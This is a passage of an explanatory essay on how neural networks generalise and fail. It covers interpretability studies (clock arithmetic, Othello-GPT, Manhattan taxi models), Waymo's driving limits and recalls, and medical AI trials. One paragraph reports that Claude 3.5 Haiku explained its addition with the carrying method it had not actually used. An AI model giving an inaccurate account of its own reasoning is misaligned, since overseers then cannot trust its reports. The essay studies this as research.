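On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add this way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network learned from 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and was tested on the rest.

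The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen, much as a lookup table with about 3,800 entries would. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

By then the network had a general method, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from its internal numbers:

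1. It turns each number into a rotation. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *ka*/113 of a full turn, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It adds the rotations for *a* and *b* using school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by *c*'s rotation and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. The correct answer leaves no angle, and its cosine is 1, the highest possible.
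4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the cosines and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would leave little room for error. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, would score 1, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. If all five frequencies counted equally, 37 would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network worse, while deleting all the others made it slightly better.

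Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method grew alongside the stored answers, but performance on unseen sums hardly changed. It jumped after that, as the network lost its stored answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the network's internal numbers. The rotation method survived because it needs smaller numbers than storing thousands of separate answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, performance on unseen sums never jumped.

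The network therefore used two quite different methods to answer the training sums perfectly, and those answers could not have shown when it switched. Its final method covers every sum it can receive. It has no input for the number 113, so there are no sums just outside its range for it to get wrong.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". To see which parts of a model affected the answer, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each later layer were enough to account for most correct answers.

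Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91 per cent of these neurons as following a simple rule of thumb. One neuron becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as the first number being even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8 and a third favours numbers below 165, only 158 satisfies all three. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

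They call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising and a real algorithm. It also fails differently from both. When the model got a sum wrong, it still had enough relevant neurons, but they raised the right answer's score slightly less than on sums it got right. Its errors are therefore likely to be scattered among its correct answers, with no clear boundary like the one at 100 in the multiplication table, and a correct answer to one sum is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for a calculator.

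In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used a method they describe in *Circuit Tracing* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one, an explanation it had learned from people's explanations of addition.

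The path for last digits is a small lookup table, but the model uses it in many places. In a list of academic references, the table helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Children also memorise a table of single-digit sums and use it to add numbers of any size, so a stored table inside a general procedure is not a sign that the whole system is pretending.

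### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, without the rules, a picture of the board or any indication of which squares were neighbours.

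On new games, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues then trained a copy on data that left out every game beginning at C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent on games it could not have memorised.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts each square's contents from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent when it used an untrained network. A network might contain this information without using it, so the researchers also altered the internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square. The network's predictions then changed to suit the new board. Its list of legal moves contained an average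 of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were judged against the new board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

Others have confirmed and refined the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board is much easier to read if the probe classifies pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Othello-GPT thus has a world model, as SHRDLU did, but it acquired the model through training rather than from a programmer.

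How widely such a model works depends on the games it learned from. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 110,000 championship games, and its preferred move was illegal 5 per cent of the time. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) forced both copies to continue after moves they had not chosen. The copy trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Champions avoid most legal moves, so their games contain few examples of play after bad ones.

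### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in models trained on street directions. Using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, they turned taxi trips into lists of directions, each with a start, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks. On new pairs of places, all three gave valid directions at least 96 per cent of the time. The first model found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

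The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, they sometimes replaced the model's choice at random with another legal turn, and the model had to continue the route on its own from there.

| Model's training routes | Valid rides with no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
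| Shortest routes on altered maps | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop to 69 per cent is roughly what one would expect if the model failed almost every time a detour took it off its planned route. Rides in the first training set average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of rides (0.99 to the power 38) would have none. A ride with a detour is no longer a shortest route, so the model had seen nothing like it in training.

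Vafa and colleagues argued that the share of legal moves is a poor test of a world model. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random would almost always make a legal move because the columns take so long to fill. A stricter test uses two partial routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. Even the random-walk model often failed this test, and a map reconstructed from its directions had impossible streets that crossed over others. They concluded that the models were very far from having the true map.

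For the random-walk model, that conclusion was wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model. Each intersection had its own pattern of activity, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections they could identify the taxi's position from the pattern at least nine times in ten. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another next to the destination, the model made the right turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when they used randomly chosen patterns.

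The model makes illegal turns because its internal signal for the taxi's position can become too weak. Thousands of intersection patterns overlap in a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can take over, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal there. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent of those in the rides used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of map-reconstruction rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

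The models trained on shortest routes did lack a good map. In the first, only 12.7 per cent of intersections passed the same test. That model did, however, have an internal pattern that represented the direction of the destination and affected its choice of turns. Vafa and colleagues' tests had correctly shown that all three models were fragile, but could not show why. The reason matters to a developer because a model with a good map might need only training on long rides, while a model without one needs a different kind of training.

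### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the early 1600s. Isaac Newton later explained these paths with a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and three colleagues, examines whether a network trained only on orbits learns Kepler's description or Newton's law.

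Researchers trained a network to predict planets' positions, which it did very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of new data and had it predict forces instead. A network that had worked out Newton's law should extend a few examples in line with that law, but this one did not. A program that searched for a formula to fit its predicted forces found a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that even 20 billion tokens of training data had not been enough for the network to learn Newton's law.

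The network didn't need Newton's law to make good predictions. A few past positions are enough to fix a planet's ellipse and its speed along it, so a network that fits curves can predict where the planet will be next year. But if a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its old ellipse, and the curve that fitted its past positions no longer predicts its future ones. Still, it would be harsh to say that the network had found nothing, since few people would say that Kepler, who didn't have Newton's law either, understood nothing about planets. *From Kepler to Newton* argues that a network's built-in biases help determine which kind of model it learns, so some transformers may not fail in this way.

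### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

Random training data gave both the Othello and taxi models a wider range, but it can still leave things out, as Bhatia (2026) shows in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*. He trained a small language model on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data was a million random starting boards, each with the full list of moves a standard solving program made.

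The model then solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with the same moves the solving program would have made. It cannot have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then chose a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board already solved. The model had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, so checking its confidence would not have revealed the mistakes.

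Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so probably none of the million training puzzles started that close. Every training solution passed through nearly solved boards at its end, but always after many moves. The model had in effect learned to finish a long solution, and this did not carry over to a board that started one move from solved.

In Bhatia's model, the easy cases are the ones outside the region, and a careful tester could easily miss this fault. Someone who sampled boards at random would need about three million to expect one easy one, while a child who tried the simplest case first would find the fault at once. Examiners of people rarely check whether someone who solves hard problems can also solve trivial ones.

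### The same picture from different networks

All these models eventually produced some wrong output that exposed their flaws. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks whose outputs were practically identical for every input. They started with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull, by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. The researchers then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same skull.

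When the researchers changed single connections in the two networks, they found one in the bred network that opened and closed the skull's mouth. In the trained network, such changes tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as left-right symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one piece disturbs unrelated parts of the picture. They hypothesise that large models may have the same defect, and that it could make them worse at generalising, creating new things and learning more.

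The trained network works just as well for anyone who only wants the skull, but the difference matters to someone who wants variations on the skull or plans to train the network further. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* offers some support for this, reporting that models whose inner biases better match the true structure of a domain also learn new tasks in that domain better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms even on clock arithmetic.

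But Kumar and colleagues did not show the defect in large language models, and some evidence suggests it may not be general. Yuan and Søgaard's seven models differed in design but learned very similar features of the Othello board. A network that draws a single skull also gains nothing by storing symmetry only once, whereas a model that handles millions of subjects would benefit more from reusing what it stores, as Claude did with its table of last digits.

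### Understanding by degrees

Beckmann and Queloz used this kind of evidence to make a more positive case in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They propose three levels of understanding, each with its own sign inside a model. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature connects the many forms something takes. To understand the state of the world, the model must connect such features into facts and keep them up to date. Principled understanding begins when a compact mechanism replaces memorised facts.

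Claude 3.5 Haiku is an example of the first level. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain below the ribs, and its features for preeclampsia became active, although the word was not in the description. When they suppressed those features, the model suggested asking her about a different symptom. Othello-GPT's board fits the second level, and the clock network's rotations fit the third. On this account, a tiny network that can only add on a clock has principled understanding of its subject, but a far more capable language model may do arithmetic without that kind of understanding.

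This answers the complaint that talk of machine understanding only relabels good performance. The clock network gave the same answers to its training sums before and after it learned the general method, but it would meet Beckmann and Queloz's third condition only afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that language models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms at once. Kumar and colleagues can agree that the mechanisms exist and still doubt that they fit together well.

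Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reject the argument that a model can't understand anything because it learned only to predict text. They think the argument confuses a simple training goal with the possibly complex processes that training produces. They also describe a misleading kind of failure, in which a language model wrongly predicts that a person will be fooled by the label on a transparent bag. Many such errors disappear when the description states that the person can see inside, so the model may lack a fact about transparent bags rather than a grasp of what other people believe.

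These findings would not have persuaded Searle, who would have called a rotation or an internal map one more pattern of symbols. The teleportation experiment shows that the map guides the model's turns as a map should. Whether that makes the map about Manhattan depends on one's theory of meaning. Under either view, the experiment is useful evidence for predicting where a system will fail.

### How far the inspection reaches

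Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on one task. Research on larger models explains selected behaviours, often by studying a substitute for the model. *Circuit Tracing* follows the steps in a "replacement model", in which the researchers have swapped parts of the original for parts that are easier to interpret. The replacement only approximates the original, so a step found in the replacement may work differently in the original.

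Researchers also choose what to look for. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by rules that a person would recognise, and warned that this may impose human ideas on the model. About 9 per cent of the important neurons fitted none of their rules. Different probes can also give very different impressions of the same network. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the taxi's position 91 per cent of the time in the model trained on shortest routes, which suggests a good map, but Beckmann and colleagues found few intersections that they could identify reliably.

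Even a correct explanation covers only the cases that the researchers examined. Finding the two paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59 doesn't show that it uses them for every sum, and it may use another mechanism outside the familiar range. The clock network is unusual because researchers could check their explanation of it against every possible input.

Anthropic has done much of this work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the company's interpretability team would turn to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for some monitors on its deployed systems. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

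## Self-driving cars and medical AI at the limits of their range, 2016 to 2026

No one can yet show by inspection that a large neural network will work everywhere, so engineers often restrict where they use it. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, formally specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself. But patients increasingly ask about their symptoms using chatbots that accept any question.

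### Operational design domains

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, specified in advance, in which it is designed to drive. These can include the area, the types of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A domain might cover the city streets of Phoenix at up to 45 miles per hour, in rain but not in snow.

What must happen when a self-driving car reaches the edge of its domain depends on how much of the driving it does. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, explains the usual scale. At Level 2, which includes the assistance systems now on sale to the public, a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the person need not watch constantly but must take over on request. A Level 4 car has no person to take over, so it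 must bring itself to a safe stop when something fails or it reaches the edge of its domain. Level 5 cars, which would have no limits, do not exist.

A written limit is of little use if the car's software doesn't enforce it. In May 2016 a Tesla running the company's Autopilot software hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that manufacturers make their cars enforce such limits.

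Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a Level 4 taxi service in several American cities. It can enforce a limit on where its cars drive, because its software can check every route against a map before the car sets off. A limit such as "no flooded roads" is harder to enforce, because the car has to recognise the flood.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no one at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

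| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human rates come from police records for ordinary cars on the same kinds of road. Because crash rates vary a great deal within a city, Waymo weights the human rates towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would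 be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage on injuries would still be 74 per cent, down from 82.

Empty cars, which have no one inside to hurt, probably don't explain the fall in injuries. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. But airbags inflate whether or not anybody is on board, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injuries did. A better objection is that "human drivers" includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The figures show that Waymo's cars do better than the present mix of drivers, which is what a city deciding whether to admit them needs to know, but not that they do better than a careful, sober driver.

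The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The total mileage is too small to compare deaths separately. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four deaths over this distance.

IIHS independently reached a similar but smaller estimate. From the reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, it counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The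 two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods and adjust the human rate differently. Both find a large advantage overall, but its size depends on the comparison.

These are averages over mostly ordinary driving, so rare conditions hardly affect them. KataGo's win rate likewise did not reflect its weakness against rings. Learning how Waymo's cars behave in unusual conditions requires looking at cases where those conditions arose.

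### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights there. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

The cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

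This can happen suddenly. Suppose 50 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. They can handle 100 requests a minute, so hardly any car waits when 60 arrive each minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 100 every minute, and a car that sends its request after ten minutes waits ten minutes for an answer. Tests of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because each car was doing what its designers intended.

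Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. A Level 4 car is supposed to stop when in difficulty, but the incident showed that this is only safe if few cars do it and they choose good places. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, and that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of stationary cars could be in the way.

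### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes the problem to a software release, deployed widely in mid-September, that changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and it wrongly put clearing the way ahead of waiting, so the car moved off.

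Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by this fault. In November it sent all 3,067 affected cars an update that made staying still for the bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. It filed a formal recall in December. A recall for a software fault may involve nothing more than reporting the defect and updating the cars.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported in January that the violations had continued and that the Austin school district had counted 24. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one from 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five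 cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

The November update could not have prevented this, since the assistant made the mistake. But it is not clear how many of the other violations had the same cause. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency knew of came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

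### Floods and closed freeways

Two more faults appeared in 2026 on faster roads. One led Waymo to recall its cars in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a flooded lane "may slow but not stop". The car detected the water, so the fault was in its response. Waymo had applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet by the time it filed the report.

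The other fault was more persistent. On 18 May Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive past closed ramps into such zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo paused its freeway rides in California and later resumed them. Between 1 October and 6 November its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

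California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* adds that the department had already imposed restrictions after the incidents in May. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in other states. At the end of the month, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault that a software update had already fixed. The other concerned the cars' handling of closed freeway lanes, which had led to three further incidents on 9 November. Waymo had no final repair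 for that fault and kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

None of the eleven incidents in the recall caused a collision or an injury. They would not have appeared in Waymo's crash comparison anyway, because it excludes freeways. The cars' good record on city streets is therefore compatible with their trouble on freeways, and California acted accordingly by letting them keep operating as normal on surface streets.

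### Does the car need to understand traffic?

The criticism that the car does not really understand traffic is too general to diagnose any of these incidents. It fits a shortage of remote staff, a conflict between two rules, a wrong answer from the assistant in Michigan and a weak response to flood water equally well, so an engineer could not have used it to decide which of them to repair. The assistant and the five people who drove past the same bus presumably knew what a school bus was, but that understanding did not help them.

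The remark is more useful as a prediction. A driver who knows that a bus has stopped so that children can cross won't think she is blocking it. If she has learned that workers close lanes with cones, she will also be wary of a lane they have closed with a parked lorry. If the software has instead learned separate responses to separate patterns, each repair should fix the reported cases but not similar ones, as happened when KataGo's developers trained it on rings.

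The freeway incidents fit this prediction fairly well, since cars were still entering closed lanes months after the first repairs. The school-bus incidents fit it less well. Violations continued after the update, but at least one had a different cause, and Waymo's account suggests that the violations have since stopped. Engineers could test the prediction directly by setting up closures with unfamiliar combinations of cones, signs and vehicles, and could interpret the results without a theory of understanding.

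A harder case is a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation* of the crash examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. A good driver slows down outside a school before any child steps out, because she knows that children may run into the road. Engineers can copy much of this with a rule that lowers the speed near schools at certain hours, but somebody has to think of that rule, and of similar rules for ice-cream vans, street parties and balls that roll into the road. The critic is right that no list of rules covers everything a driver's general knowledge would. How much that matters depends on how often the missing cases come up and how bad the results are. On city streets, the crash figures so far suggest that the cars'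 other advantages outweigh this weakness.

### From the examination to the patient

Medical AI also performs impressively on average. By early 2025, the best language models correctly answered more than nine in ten questions from doctors' licensing examinations. MYCIN's advice on meningitis had looked just as good in its evaluation, but that evaluation didn't cover diseases outside the program's range, such as cholera.

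In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested whether the models could still answer such questions without a familiar pattern. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard collection and replaced the correct option in each with "none of the other answers". A doctor judged that 68 of the altered questions still made sense. A candidate who had worked out the diagnosis would see it was missing from the list and choose the new option.

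| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 |

The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell least. The other models often chose an option that was merely the best of those left, which suggests that part of their original scores came from comparing options rather than working out the answer.

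The change probably makes the questions harder for people too. Candidates could answer the original question by recognising the right option, but to choose "none of the other answers" with confidence they have to rule out all the others. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so nobody knows how much of the fall is specific to machines. With 68 questions, each answer moves a score by about 1.5 percentage points. The largest falls are far too big to be due to chance, but these are old models, and the results for the two reasoning models suggest that newer ones would lose less.

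Patients don't arrive with a list of options. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford led a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, to see what happens when members of the public consult a model. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a young man develops a terrible headache on a night out. The researchers gave them to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They assigned each person at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

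Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the people without a model.

Much of the models' knowledge did not help users in conversation. Users left out important symptoms, often because they didn't know the symptoms mattered. The models' replies included several possible conditions, and users did not reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

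Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted how the real people would do. A company that tested its chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients would therefore have missed the problem.

The trial has two main limits. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and take the answer more seriously. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for details a user has left out, but a high score on exam questions would not show that they are.

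### Trials in clinics

Models have done better where their developers gave them a specific task and a doctor saw the patient afterwards. In a study that Google and a Boston hospital reported in 2026, a chatbot called AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their appointments and suggested possible diagnoses. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. When the final diagnoses were checked eight weeks later, AMIE's list had included the right one in 90 per cent of cases. Assessors who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but thought the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. This is encouraging evidence from real patients, but the study covered only one centre and had no comparison group.

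A larger Chinese trial, also from 2026, randomly assigned 2,069 patients, some of whom first spoke to a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a summary for the specialist. Their consultations were 29 per cent shorter, at about 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor, but the trial did not show that they became healthier. It makes sense that the result differs from Bean's, because PreA led the interview, so patients did not have to guess which symptoms were important, and a specialist interpreted what it wrote.

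In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health tested a program that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits in 2025, clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those without it. The program could be wrong without doing much harm, because the clinician decided whether to follow a warning.

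### Limits that a machine can check

California's order that Waymo stay off freeways was simple and easy to obey, because identifying a freeway on a map requires no driving skill. An order to stay out of closed lanes would have addressed the fault more directly, but it would not have worked, because a car cannot avoid a closure it fails to recognise. Waymo therefore had to give up many safe freeway trips to prevent a few dangerous ones.

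Most limits on a medical chatbot are like the closed lane. Suppose a company lets its chatbot discuss minor ailments but not emergencies, and a user asks whether his bad headache is minor. To apply the limit, the chatbot would have to make the diagnosis that the limit was meant to prevent. The company could refuse all questions about headaches, as Waymo now avoids all freeways, but it would mostly turn away people with harmless headaches and still miss the user with an emergency who mentions only a stiff neck.

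It may not be possible to say in advance where such a limit should lie. Bedi's altered questions covered the same diseases and patients as the originals and differed in only one answer option, so any list of permitted subjects would have allowed both versions.

Some medical systems avoid these difficulties because their makers have defined the task as narrowly as a car's route. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reading them. It is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with the eye disease, and for pictures from a particular camera. A clinic can check both conditions before it takes a photograph. The program also rejects pictures whose quality is too poor to grade. In a trial at ten clinics it detected 87 per cent of patients who had the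 disease and cleared 91 per cent of those who did not. It cannot recognise most other eye diseases, but a clinic that knows this can still use it to decide who should see a specialist.

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that a narrow system can be enough. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which published its main results in *The Lancet* in 2026, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Earlier results had shown that this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

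The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next and include those that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI screening was worse, and it was not. AI screening also detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without AI, and did not increase false alarms. The researchers could measure all this without knowing whether the program understood cancer. But the trial covered only one country and one make of scanner, and the pneumonia network had learned to recognise hospitals, so a hospital with different equipment should still test the program on its own scans.

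Enforcing a limit burdens the people whose cases fall outside it. When Google tried its eye-disease program in Thai clinics, nurses often had to take the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the program rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 pictures. Rejecting them was safer than guessing, but some patients then had to travel to a specialist at another clinic, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

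## How people misjudge the limits, and how deployment can allow for them, 2023 to 2026

The nurses in the Thai clinics at least knew when the eye-disease program had rejected a picture. People who use a general-purpose chatbot at work rarely get such a signal, because it answers almost any request in the same fluent prose. They have to decide for themselves what to give it, so their results depend on both its actual limits and where they think those limits are.

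### Consultants with GPT-4

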